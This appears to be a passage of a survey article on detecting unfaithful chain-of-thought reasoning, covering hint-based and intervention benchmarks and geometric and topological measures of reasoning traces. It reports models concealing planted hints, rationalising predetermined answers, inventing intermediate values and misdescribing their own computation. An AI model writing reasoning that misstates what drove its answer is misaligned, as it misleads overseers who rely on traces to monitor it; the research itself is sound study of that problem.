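# The geometry and topology of reasoning traces as signs of faithfulness

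## What makes written reasoning load-bearing or rationalised

A chain of thought, or trace, is the text that a large language model writes between a question and its final answer. Users first got this text by asking models to think step by step, but developers now train "reasoning models" to write it unprompted, often at great length. Writing a trace improves accuracy on mathematics and other multi-step tasks. The trace also appears to show how the model reached its answer, and many people rely on it for that. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chain of thought, and estimated that 21.7% of them base a method or safety argument on the assumption that the trace accurately describes the model's computation.

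A model's written reasoning does not always show how it reached its answer. The trace may justify an answer that came from somewhere else, such as a memorised fact or a hint in the question, and a fluent justification looks much like real working. Several research groups therefore study the shape of the reasoning instead of its wording. Some study the path that a model's internal state follows while it writes, and others study the graph of which sentences depend on which. Whether either approach can tell real working from justification depends on how the two differ, which in turn depends on how a model produces text.

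### How a model writes a trace

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. This loop produces both the reasoning trace and the answer, which is the last part of the text.

In one run, the computation passes through a stack of layers, each of which holds a vector, called an activation, for every token. These vectors have 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and 2,560 in Qwen3-4B, which has 36. Each layer adjusts the vectors and passes them up, and the top layer's vector at the last token determines the probabilities for the next token. Tokens affect one another through attention, which mixes a weighted selection from the vectors of earlier tokens into each token's vector. An activation trajectory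 is the series of activations recorded at one layer as the text grows, which forms an ordered set of points in a space of several thousand dimensions. The term also covers the series at one token from the bottom layer to the top.

Attention makes rationalisation possible. When the model computes the answer, it can attend to the trace or directly to the question, which comes earlier in the same sequence. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe one route from prompt to trace to answer and another from prompt straight to answer. A model can use either or both, and the visible text may be the same whichever it uses.

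The activations may also contain the answer well before the text does. To check, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from an activation. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used probes and found that instruction-tuned models have often determined their answer before the trace begins. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) planted a hint in multiple-choice questions, and their probes predicted whether the model would rationalise the hinted option before it generated the first token of reasoning.

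A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) found that probes could predict whether a model would ignore, correct or follow an error in its trace. Yet pushing the activations along the probe's direction did not change the behaviour in 11,556 generations. A version with eight directions did flip about a quarter of the error-following cases at its strongest setting.

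### Faithful, load-bearing, rationalised

A trace is load-bearing if the answer causally depends on it, so that changing the text would change the answer. It is rationalised, or post-hoc, if it justifies an answer that was already fixed in another way. It is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Being faithful is a stricter condition than being load-bearing, because an answer can depend on a trace that omits something else that influenced it.

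A problem from Barez and colleagues illustrates how rationalised reasoning can be correct and load-bearing reasoning can be wrong. The task is to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The correct working gives a hypotenuse of 13 cm and a perimeter of 30 cm. Suppose a model has seen this triangle so often in training that the answer 30 is fixed from the start. It writes the correct working anyway, but the trace is rationalised, because the model still answers 30 if someone changes the 13 to 16. Now suppose another model miscalculates the hypotenuse as 16, adds 5, 12 and 16, and answers 33. Its trace is wrong but load-bearing, and a reader can see where the 33 came from. Both traces might read equally well. The first case is plausible, since Barez and colleagues describe a trace in which the model computed 16 and then, without comment, added "the hypotenuse length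 of 13".

The same authors set out four criteria for a faithful trace: its steps must be causally relevant, the conclusion must depend on them, the account must include all the critical causes, and the reasoning must be sound. They call the four jointly necessary, yet concede that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. Soundness is better treated as a separate property, as the triangle suggests.

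Jia and colleagues put related conditions into the language of information theory, with P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer:

- Sufficiency: the uncertainty about the answer given the trace, H(A | C), is low.
- Completeness: once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- Necessity: A depends causally on C.

A trace can meet the first condition and fail the last, as with the model that already had its 30. They point out that a transcript alone cannot establish necessity. Testing for it requires altering the trace, or blocking the answer's attention to it, and observing what happens to the answer. Even this measurement can mislead. On questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of traces and a distilled DeepSeek model in 54.3%, but the score based on blocking attention to the trace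 ranked the two models in the wrong order.

These lists rest on two notions that the literature often conflates. Observable faithfulness means that the steps are valid and consistent with the answer. Causal faithfulness means that the text reflects what caused the answer. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, separate the two by training tiny models on strings of arithmetic modulo 97, such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. A model can compute the final 96 from the middle expression, or skip the middle and compute it from the first one. On clean data the two rules produce identical text, and they differ only when the middle expression is altered. If the 18 is replaced with 30, the stepwise rule gives 11, while the skipping rule still gives 96. The trained models learned the stepwise rule when the error rate in the middle expressions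 of the training data was below a critical level, and learned to skip when it was above that level.

A reader of the text alone can therefore assess only the observable kind. Mittal and Arike (2026) built the *C2-Faith* benchmark on this kind, and a trace passes if each step follows and no essential step is missing. They call the first condition "causal", by which they mean logical support between sentences, not events inside a model. For the other kind, *SIFT* (2026) defines a yes-or-no variable for whether the computation described in the trace produced the answer. Every study needs a proxy for this variable because, as the paper acknowledges, nobody can observe it directly.

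### Labels from expert readers

One stand-in is the judgement of people who read traces closely. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected over 1,000 traces from four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on algebra, logic, common misconceptions and biomedicine. Two experts marked each trace as faithful or not, and were told to ignore whether the answer was correct.

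The unfaithful traces fall into two categories. In post-hoc reasoning (41.66% of them), the steps appear to justify a predetermined answer. The most common sign is a trace that argues at length for the chosen option and hardly considers the others. Spurious reasoning chains (57.71%) look coherent but lack a real connection to the question or the answer, and nearly half of these skip an essential step. Each category has four such signs.

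Agreement between the annotators was high, with Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 100 is perfect) between 81.0 and 97.2 depending on the domain. Kappa was calculated after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve, so it reflects the consistency of the final labels more than how easily two people recognise an unfaithful trace on their own. The agreement is also only about the text, since, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, the model's internal reasoning path is unobservable and they rely on visible signals instead.

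One of their published examples shows how much depends on interpretation. Asked what "coma" originally stood for, a model said the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep, concluded that it did not stand for any phrase, and chose the correct option. The annotators marked the trace unfaithful because it overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation. But the question is whether "coma" began as an acronym, and a Greek origin is a good reason to say no. It is hard to see this label as evidence about the model's computation.

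Correctness also affects the labels, despite the instructions. Shen and colleagues count 605 correct and faithful traces, 185 correct and unfaithful, 189 wrong and faithful, and 204 wrong and unfaithful. They rightly stress that correctness and faithfulness can diverge, but the two are far from independent. Of the traces with correct answers, 23% are unfaithful, compared with 52% of those with wrong answers. On these counts, a detector that flagged every wrong answer as unfaithful and passed every correct one would reach 64% balanced accuracy without measuring faithfulness. Any shape-based detector tested on this benchmark has to beat that figure for its score to mean much.

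### Labels from planted hints

In a second method, the experimenter gives the model a known reason to change its answer by adding a hint to the question ("a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B"). The experimenter then keeps the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer and checks whether the trace mentions the hint. Young (2026) did this in *Lie to Me* with 12 open-weight reasoning models, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. When a hint had changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time.

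Those rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), also by Young, three classifiers rated 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of the same 10,276 traces faithful. For hints that appeal to a user's opinion, a pipeline of keyword patterns and model judges rated 97.3% of traces faithful, while a single judge that checked whether the hint had served as a reason rated 53.9% faithful. The two can disagree because a trace can mention a hint and then attribute the answer to something else. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first among the models under one classifier and seventh under another.

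*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) introduces BonaFide, the benchmark of this type that matters most for detectors of shape. It tests existing metrics on traces whose faithfulness is known from how they were made, and concludes that the metrics don't measure faithfulness. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes and uses the part of BonaFide with misleading hints. Each question in this part includes a hint towards a wrong answer, in one of six forms such as a user's opinion, metadata or an error message, and only traces whose answer follows the hint are kept. A trace counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint, and as unfaithful if it follows the hint without saying so or credits an invented source. The paper's evaluation set contains 1,016 traces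 from ten models, on 541 questions of factual recall, expert knowledge and medical diagnosis.

The two benchmarks lean in opposite directions, as the class counts in Wang and colleagues show. (Their totals for FaithCoT-Bench differ somewhat from those of Shen and colleagues.)

| Data | Traces | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithCoT-Bench, algebra | 354 | 273 | 81 | 22.9% |
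| FaithCoT-Bench, logic | 400 | 273 | 127 | 31.8% |
| FaithCoT-Bench, misconceptions | 389 | 280 | 109 | 28.0% |
| FaithCoT-Bench, biomedicine | 161 | 96 | 65 | 40.4% |
| BonaFide, misleading hints | 1,016 | 127 | 889 | 87.5% |

A program that called every BonaFide trace unfaithful would be right 87.5% of the time, so balanced accuracy is used instead, on which it would score 50%. The design has one advantage over expert labels, which is that every retained answer is wrong, so a detector cannot do well by detecting errors in the answer. It might still do well by detecting that a trace mentions a hint, which is a matter of the trace's topic rather than its faithfulness.

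Wang and colleagues also report how older metrics performed on BonaFide with two different models. Early answering, which cuts the trace short and checks whether the answer has already settled, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.54 and 0.52, barely above guessing. Information gain reached 0.74 and 0.77, so the paper's sweeping title may not fit every metric equally. The activations and probabilities came from replay models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, which read traces that other models had written, so neither result directly tests the models that wrote them. A replay model may depend on a trace more or less than the original model did.

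Zaman and Srivastava (2025) raise a deeper objection to hint labels in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, arguing that they confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness, since any short text must leave out most of what a distributed computation does. They tested whether a trace that never mentions the hint can still carry its effect. Write x for the plain question, c for the trace it produces, c_h for the trace that the hinted question produces, and p for the probability of the hinted answer. The indirect effect is the average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c). Both terms use the plain question, so the hint can act only through the trace. With the professor hint, this effect differed reliably from zero in all three of their smaller models on all three datasets. A trace that carries the hint's effect without mentioning it is unfaithful by BonaFide's rule but load-bearing by the definition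 above. The title of *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests the same account, in which the hint tilts the reasoning as it unfolds.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces per question. With 16 attempts, the chance that Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once approached 0.9, while traces rarely mentioned hints hidden in metadata, however many samples they took. This may show only that the model sometimes mentions a hint, not that it usually does. Their judge was poor at spotting mentions, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, though their comparisons with other faithfulness tests held up on traces that contained no hint words. These results don't show that every trace omitting the hint is faithful, but they do suggest that the omission is weak evidence that the written reasoning had no effect on the answer.

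*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post that extends these tests to newer systems, shows two further limits. Every Claude model tested disclosed wrong hints more often than correct ones, so a benchmark of wrong hints probably overstates how candid models are in general. Many of the newest proprietary models also expose only a summary of their reasoning, so for them the label applies to the summary.

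### Labels from interventions

The remaining method changes the trace and observes the effect on the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard versions, including cutting a trace short and inserting mistakes. Jia and Mu refined the mistake-insertion test by taking questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupting one step of the trace, deleting everything after it and making the model continue. The model might carry on as if the error were absent (silent bypass), point it out and recover (self-correction), or follow it to a wrong answer (error propagation).

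Gemma-2-9B followed the inserted error more often on harder tasks. It did so in 3.9% of continuations on grade-school mathematics, where it normally answers 86.5% of questions correctly, in 22.3% on a general-knowledge test, and in 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, where its normal accuracy is 57.9%. On the grade-school mathematics, it silently bypassed the error 94.5% of the time. Part of the contrast between tasks could reflect the different kinds of error inserted, but in a further test that crossed error type with task, difficulty explained nearly all of the variation.

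This is the most direct evidence on whether a trace is load-bearing, but it covers only part of faithfulness. Jia and Mu claim only a link from trace to answer and leave aside whether the trace describes the computation behind it. A correct final answer is also ambiguous evidence about whether the trace is load-bearing, because a model that writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7" has clearly used the text but is grouped with models that ignored it, or bypassed it. The split between these two outcomes depends heavily on the judging model's instructions, and rewording them moved the share of bypasses among the recovered answers from 4.0% to 89.2%. By contrast, two human annotators agreed on all 500 sampled cases about which continuations had propagated the error.

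Label quality directly affects what a detector learns. Jia and Mu's probe scored 99.9% against labels from a crude keyword rule, but 75.0% on the same activations after a language model relabelled the cases. The higher score largely reflected an artefact of the keyword rule.

### Three predictions about shape

The central hypothesis of Wang, He and colleagues is that a rationalised trace should follow a differently shaped activation path, because a model that has fixed its answer before the first sentence has less left to compute while it writes. Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, offer early evidence of this from Qwen3-4B. They inserted flawed steps into traces and tracked the activations along a single direction that separates safe from unsafe requests. The resulting shift lasted for many steps when the answer depended on the trace, but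 soon faded when it didn't. However, they had identified the dependent cases by their sensitivity to inserted errors, so some of this difference was bound to appear. Question difficulty is the obvious rival explanation for a difference in path, since it closely tracks dependence in Jia and Mu's data.

The next prediction is that a rationalised trace should have a sparse or broken dependency graph, with few or no arrows leading to the answer. In this graph, each sentence is a node, and an arrow runs from one sentence to a later one that depends on it. Skipped steps and ignored errors both fit the prediction. Planted hints are a harder case, because the derivation can have every link in place. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer is 4, where the model worked backwards and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 to make the derivation reach 4. Zaman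 and Srivastava found that a hint can also take effect through a trace that never mentions it, and the graph of such a trace can be complete too.

Finally, the written structure of a rationalised trace should fail to match the internal computation. The standard example is Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition of 36 and 59. The model answered correctly and, when asked how, described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. An attribution graph, which estimates how internal features contribute to the next token, instead showed features resembling a lookup table, for adding "something near 36 to something near 60", working alongside others that calculate. This prediction comes closest to what faithfulness means, but a match would not prove a trace faithful, because the trace and the computation can agree on parts that do little to produce the answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026)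 found across five models that traces and direct answers generally engage the same internal concepts, but that the effect of removing those shared concepts on the answer's probability varied substantially from layer to layer.

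## How the shape of a path or a graph is measured

To test whether rationalised traces have a different shape, researchers must reduce a path or graph to a few numbers. Most of the measures come from geometry, topology and network science, and are older than language models. Each leaves out some facts about a trace, including facts that determine whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

The input is usually an ordered list of vectors, one per token or per sentence. The vectors may be activations, or sentence embeddings that a separate model assigns to pieces of text according to their meaning. The running example here is a trace of four sentences whose vectors are the corners of a square with sides of length 1: corner 1 at (0, 0), corner 2 at (1, 0), corner 3 at (1, 1) and corner 4 at (0, 1).

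### Length, directness and bending

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, record the activation at a given layer once every ten tokens. Call the recorded states h₀, h₁, …, h_T. Three measures follow directly:

- Path length: L = |h₁ − h₀| + |h₂ − h₁| + … + |h_T − h_(T−1)|
- Net displacement: Δ = |h_T − h₀|
- Directness: D = Δ / L, which lies between 0 and 1

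A path that visits the corners of a unit square in order follows three sides and ends 1 away from its start. Its length L is 3, its start-to-end distance Δ is 1, and its directness D = Δ/L is 1/3. Four points spaced 1 apart on a straight line also give L = 3, but Δ = 3 and D = 1. Longer paths tend to be less direct whatever the model is doing, which complicates comparisons between short and long traces.

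Directness describes the whole path, while curvature describes the bend at each point. The commonest version is the turning angle. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the steps between neighbouring tokens, v_k = x_(k+1) − x_k, and computes the angle between each step and the next:

c_k = arccos( v_(k+1) · v_k / (|v_(k+1)| |v_k|) )

The angle is 0° where the path runs straight and 180° where it doubles back. In the square it is 90° at both inner corners.

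*The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) applies Menger curvature to reasoning paths. The Menger curvature of three consecutive points is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle through them. It equals four times the area of the triangle they form, divided by the product of the three side lengths. If u and v are two sides from the same corner, the area is ½ √(|u|²|v|² − (u·v)²) in any number of dimensions. For example, any three corners of the unit square lie on a circle of radius about 0.71, so their Menger curvature is about 1.41.

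The two curvatures can give different results. Doubling the size of the square leaves the turning angles at 90° but halves the Menger curvature. A path that runs along a line and then turns straight back has a turning angle of 180°, but its Menger curvature is 0 because the three points are still in line. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports both, and normalises the path before computing the Menger curvature. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) uses "temporal curvature" to mean the cosine of the turning angle, so a value of 1 means a straight path. A claim that one kind of trace has "higher curvature" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula was used.

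### Intrinsic dimension

A path through a space with several thousand dimensions may stay close to a surface with far fewer, just as a rolled-up sheet of paper is two-dimensional although it occupies three-dimensional space. The number of dimensions of that surface is called the intrinsic dimension. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, which estimates this number using only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours.

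For each point, let r₁ and r₂ be the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and let μ = r₂/r₁. If the points are scattered evenly at that scale in d dimensions, the chance that μ exceeds a value x is x^(−d). For example, the chance that the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest is 1/2 in one dimension and about 1/1000 in ten, so ratios close to 1 indicate many dimensions. The average of log μ is 1/d, so Gjølbye and colleagues estimate d by inverting that average. Facco and colleagues fit a line to the distribution of the ratios, after discarding the highest 10%. With 2,500 points, their method gave 2.01 for a rolled-up sheet and 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube.

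The estimated dimension depends on the number of points. For a flat plane with slight noise in 20 other directions, Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 2 from about 1,000 points. The estimate rose with more points, because neighbours were then close enough together for the noise to affect it, and fell towards 1 with very few. They recommend repeating the calculation on smaller and smaller samples and looking for a range of sample sizes where the estimate stays steady.

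That is difficult with a single trace. A trace of 300 tokens, recorded every ten tokens, has about 30 states. A state's nearest neighbours may be the ones just before and after it, but the derivation assumes that the points are evenly scattered. The formula can also fail badly on a handful of points. In the toy examples, the inverted average gives 2.9 dimensions for the four points on a line, and infinity for the square, where every ratio is exactly 1.

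### Persistent homology

Persistent homology ignores the path and treats the vectors as a cloud of points. *A Roadmap for the Computation of Persistent Homology* (Otter, Porter and colleagues, 2015) is a standard introduction. The method requires a rule for the distance between any two points. It draws an edge between every pair of points no more than a chosen distance t apart, then fills in a triangle wherever three points are all joined to one another, a tetrahedron wherever four are, and so on. The result is called the Vietoris–Rips complex at scale t.

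Homology counts this object's connected clusters (H0) and its loops (H1), which are closed circuits of edges that no triangles fill. The two counts are the Betti numbers β₀ and β₁. The value of β₁ is the number of independent circuits of edges minus the number that the triangles fill in.

Persistence tracks features as t grows. Increasing t only adds edges and triangles, so each complex contains the one before it, and we can follow a feature from the scale where it appears (its birth) to the scale where it disappears (its death). A bar from birth to death represents each feature, and the bars together form the barcode. The Betti curve plots the number of bars present at each scale t.

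The square has four separate clusters while t is below 1. At t = 1 all four sides appear and join the corners into a single cluster, so three H0 bars end at 1 and the fourth never ends. The sides also form a circuit with no triangles to fill it, so a loop is born. At t = √2, about 1.41, the diagonals appear. The six edges now form three independent circuits, but four triangles fill them all, and the loop dies. The four points on a line have the same H0 bars and no loop.

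Papers define the scale differently. Otter and colleagues' formal definition joins points up to 2ε apart, so every number in the barcode is half what it would be under the rule used here, which joins points no more than t apart. *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* (2026) notes the same factor of two. Otter and colleagues also note that treating long bars as structure and short ones as noise is widespread but not correct in general.

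To compare traces, researchers usually reduce each barcode to a set of numbers. In *The Shape of Reasoning*, Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025) embed each step of a trace, compute the H0 and H1 bars, and derive 28 numbers from them. Some describe the Betti curve, such as the scale it is centred on and how widely it spreads.

The main mathematical argument for persistent homology is that small errors in the data make only small changes to the barcode. Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, prove this in the form

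d_b(barcode of X, barcode of Y) ≤ 2 d_GH(X, Y)

Here d_GH, the Gromov–Hausdorff distance, is half the largest change in any pairwise distance under the best matching of the points of X with those of Y. The bottleneck distance d_b is the largest shift in any endpoint under the best matching of the bars of the two barcodes, with very short bars allowed to vanish. If no point moves by more than 0.05, no pairwise distance or bar endpoint changes by more than 0.1. The bar for the square's loop, which has length 0.41, must therefore keep a length of at least 0.21.

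The guarantee applies to single bars and is weaker for totals. In a trace with 1,000 points, 999 H0 bars could each shift by 0.1 in the same direction, which would change their sum by almost 100.

### Clusters and the minimum spanning tree

The lifetimes of the H0 bars, leaving out the one that never ends, add up to the length of the minimum spanning tree. This tree is the set of edges with the smallest total length that connects all the points without forming a circuit.

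*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) gives a short proof using Kruskal's algorithm, a standard way to build a minimum spanning tree. The algorithm goes through all possible edges from shortest to longest and keeps each one only if it connects two separate clusters. An H0 bar ends exactly when two clusters merge, at a scale equal to the length of the edge that connects them. So n points give n − 1 kept edges and n − 1 deaths, and the edge lengths equal the death scales. In the square, any three of the four sides make a minimum spanning tree, and their total length of 3 equals the total length of the three bars that die at 1.

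A path that visits every point once is a spanning tree, so the H0 total, which is the length of the shortest spanning tree, cannot exceed the path length L. The two are equal when a path visits the corners of a square in order, but L is larger when the path jumps back and forth across the same points.

In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) use this total to decide at which layer to steer a model, which means adding a vector to its activations to change its behaviour. They show that moving the whole cloud leaves the total unchanged and that doubling every distance doubles it. One long edge between two distant groups can make up much of the total, so they also report the longest edge's share of it.

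### Changing the order

If the path visits the same four corners in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, it crosses one diagonal, follows a side and crosses the other diagonal. Its length is 2√2 + 1, about 3.83, and it still ends 1 away from where it began, so directness falls to about 0.26.

| Measure | Square, order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Square, order 1, 3, 2, 4 | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | 3 | 3.83 | 3 |
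| Directness | 0.33 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Turning angles | 90°, 90° | 135°, 135° | 0°, 0° |
| Menger curvature | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Finite H0 bars | three, dying at 1 | three, dying at 1 | three, dying at 1 |
| H1 bar | 1 to 1.41 | 1 to 1.41 | none |

The barcode is the same for both orders because its construction doesn't use order. When a model embeds each sentence separately, as in Tan and colleagues' method, shuffling the sentences of a proof gives exactly the same barcode. A model computes activations from the preceding text, so running it on shuffled sentences would produce new vectors, but the barcode calculation still ignores the order of those vectors. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis* (2025) describes an embedded chain of thought as a temporally ordered sequence, a trajectory and a point cloud, but a Vietoris–Rips complex uses only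 the point cloud.

A barcode also cannot show which of two statements is the premise and which is the conclusion, because the distance between them is the same in both directions. A path's length, directness and turning angles do depend on the order of its steps, but they stay the same when the whole path is reversed. An argument depends on both order and direction, and barcodes capture neither, so any link a study finds between barcodes and good reasoning must come from something else, such as how varied the sentences are.

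### Graph measures

Graphs can keep the order and direction that a point cloud loses, but this depends on what the arrows mean. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Reasoning*, split traces at line breaks, average the activations within each piece, and sort the averages from all questions into 200 clusters. Each cluster becomes a node, and arrows connect the clusters that a trace visits in succession. The paper calls the result a reasoning graph, but its arrows show which cluster came next, not which step depends on which. Unlike a dependency graph, whose arrows always run from earlier sentences to later ones, it can contain cycles, because a trace may return to an earlier cluster.

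The same measures apply to both kinds of graph. The diameter is the length of the longest of the shortest routes between pairs of connected nodes. Minegishi and colleagues set the length of each arrow to the distance between the cluster centres it joins. They found larger diameters in deeper layers and interpret this as broader exploration, but the diameters would also increase if activation vectors simply grew longer with depth.

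A node's clustering coefficient is the fraction of pairs of its neighbours that are also linked to each other, and C is the average over nodes with at least two neighbours. The small-world index combines C with ℓ, the average length of the shortest routes. Humphries and Gurney (2008), in *Network ‘Small-World-Ness’*, define it by comparison with a random graph that has the same numbers of nodes and links:

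S = (C / C_rand) / (ℓ / ℓ_rand)

With N nodes and an average of K links per node, C_rand is roughly K/(N − 1) and ℓ_rand is roughly ln N / ln K. A value above 1 indicates a small world, which is a network with tight local groups and short routes between them.

On small graphs the index is very unstable. In a plain chain of four sentences, where each depends only on the one before, no node's neighbours are linked, so C = 0 and S = 0. If the third sentence also uses the first, that one extra arrow changes C to 0.78, ℓ to 1.33 and S to 1.75, which is enough for the graph to count as a "small world".

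In the real networks that Humphries and Gurney studied, S grew almost in proportion to the number of nodes, so a longer trace could score higher merely for being longer. They also found that a freshwater food web with 92 nodes had an S of 1.7 under one common definition of clustering and 0.74 under another. Minegishi and colleagues' formulas appear to measure ℓ in activation distance but ℓ_rand in number of links. If so, rescaling the activations would change S.

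The diameter, clustering and small-world index of a dependency graph don't capture the direction of its arrows either, since all three stay the same when every arrow is reversed. One has to follow the arrows to find out whether the premises lead to the answer.

### Layer, distance and sentence splitting

Before computing any of these measures, a researcher has to choose a layer, a distance and a way to split the text, and each choice can change the result.

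Gjølbye and colleagues recorded five evenly spaced layers and correlated problem difficulty with directness, after correcting for length. On competitive programming, the correlation for reasoning models was positive at every layer, between +0.26 and +0.48. On logic puzzles about whether a set of conditions can all hold, it ranged from −0.30 at one layer to +0.49 at another. They report the median over layers, which is a reasonable safeguard because reporting only the best layer could have given either sign.

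Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance. Cosine distance, which Tan and colleagues use, is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, measured from the origin, so it does not depend on their lengths. If the unit square is shifted so that its corners are at (1, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 1), its Euclidean barcode stays the same. Under cosine distance, the first two corners lie in the same direction from the origin, so they count as a single point and the loop disappears.

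How the vectors are scaled can affect the results. Nguyen and colleagues ranked the layers of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by the H0 total and steered the model at the top three. With standardised vectors, the average probability of the intended answer was 61.07%, below the 64.26% without steering. When they also rescaled each vector to length 1, steering at the layers then ranked highest raised the probability to 79.71%. For a Llama model of similar size, the rescaling made the result slightly worse.

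Changing how the text is split into sentences has similar effects. Suppose the software treats the second and third sentences of the square as one and averages their vectors to (1, 0.5). Directness rises from 0.33 to 0.45, and there is no loop, because a triangle is filled in as soon as its last edge appears. Recording states less often can only shorten a path, which raises its directness if the endpoints stay the same. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a different embedding model, segmentation or distance can create or remove cycles without changing the logic of the text. The stability theorem does little to rule this out, because these changes can be large.

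### Adding time and direction

Several extensions account for time. The simplest adds the points one by one. If the joining distance is fixed at 1 and the square's corners are added in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, there is a single cluster throughout, and the loop appears with the last corner. In the order 1, 3, 2, 4, corners 1 and 3 form separate clusters until corner 2 joins them. Unlike the ordinary barcode, this record distinguishes the two orders.

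The approach works because each stage contains the previous one, which is no longer true if old sentences drop out as new ones arrive or if the points move from one layer to the next. *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (2026) notes that complexes built from neighbouring activations are generally not nested across layers or training steps. *A differentiability framework for zigzag persistent homology via linear interpolation* (2026) points out that computing a separate barcode at each step does not match features across time. A loop at one step may therefore be unrelated to a loop at the next.

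Zigzag persistence solves the matching problem by allowing pieces to disappear as well as appear. *HalluZig* (2026) uses it to detect false statements from changes in a model's attention between layers, and defines it on a sequence of complexes such as K₀ ⊆ K₁ ⊇ K₂ ⊆ …, where each complex contains the next or is contained in it. The result is again a barcode, but each bar shows the steps at which a feature existed instead of the distances.

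Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, apply the method to the layers of a model. They link each point to its nearest neighbours at every layer, and between adjacent layers they insert the structure common to both. Short bars mean that the points rearrange quickly from layer to layer, and long bars mean that they keep their relative positions. Each point is the last token of a different prompt, so the bars describe how the model organises many texts, not how it reasons through one. Studying a single trace this way would require using its sentences as the points.

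A researcher could also let time and distance vary together, but Otter and colleagues explain that there is in general no barcode with more than one parameter. Adding time would still not show which sentences support which others.

Dowker complexes, which Chazal and colleagues also cover, come closer to that because they accept any table of numbers Λ(l, w), even an asymmetric one. If the entry is small when sentence w depends heavily on sentence l, a group of sentences is joined whenever a single sentence depends on all of them. A Dowker complex can therefore use dependence directly, whereas a Vietoris–Rips complex uses similarity. But by a theorem of Dowker's, swapping premises and conclusions throughout the table leaves the barcode unchanged, so the barcode still doesn't show the overall direction of dependence.

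### Measuring changes and scoring detectors

Studies that delete or alter a sentence need a number for how much the model's predictions change. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities before the change, P, and after it, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ p log(p/q)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes, such as next tokens, and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and deleting a sentence makes them 0.5 each. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.37. Swapping P and Q gives 0.51, so researchers need to state which order they use. A large divergence over the next tokens does not necessarily mean the reasoning has changed, because the model may only be phrasing the same point differently.

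A detector gives each trace a score, and AUROC measures how well the scores separate unfaithful traces from faithful ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unfaithful trace scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one, with ties counting as half. If two unfaithful traces score 0.9 and 0.6 and two faithful ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the unfaithful trace scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below that means the detector tends to score faithful traces higher than unfaithful ones.

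Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy needs a cut-off. It averages the share of unfaithful traces that the detector flags and the share of faithful traces that it passes. If the detector flags every trace that scores above 0.5, it catches both unfaithful traces and passes one of the two faithful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.75. Raising the cut-off to 0.65 lowers this to 0.5, although the scores and the AUROC are unchanged. Researchers therefore need to set the cut-off on separate data, because tuning it on the test traces will make a detector look better than it is.

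## What topology has shown in brains and in neural networks

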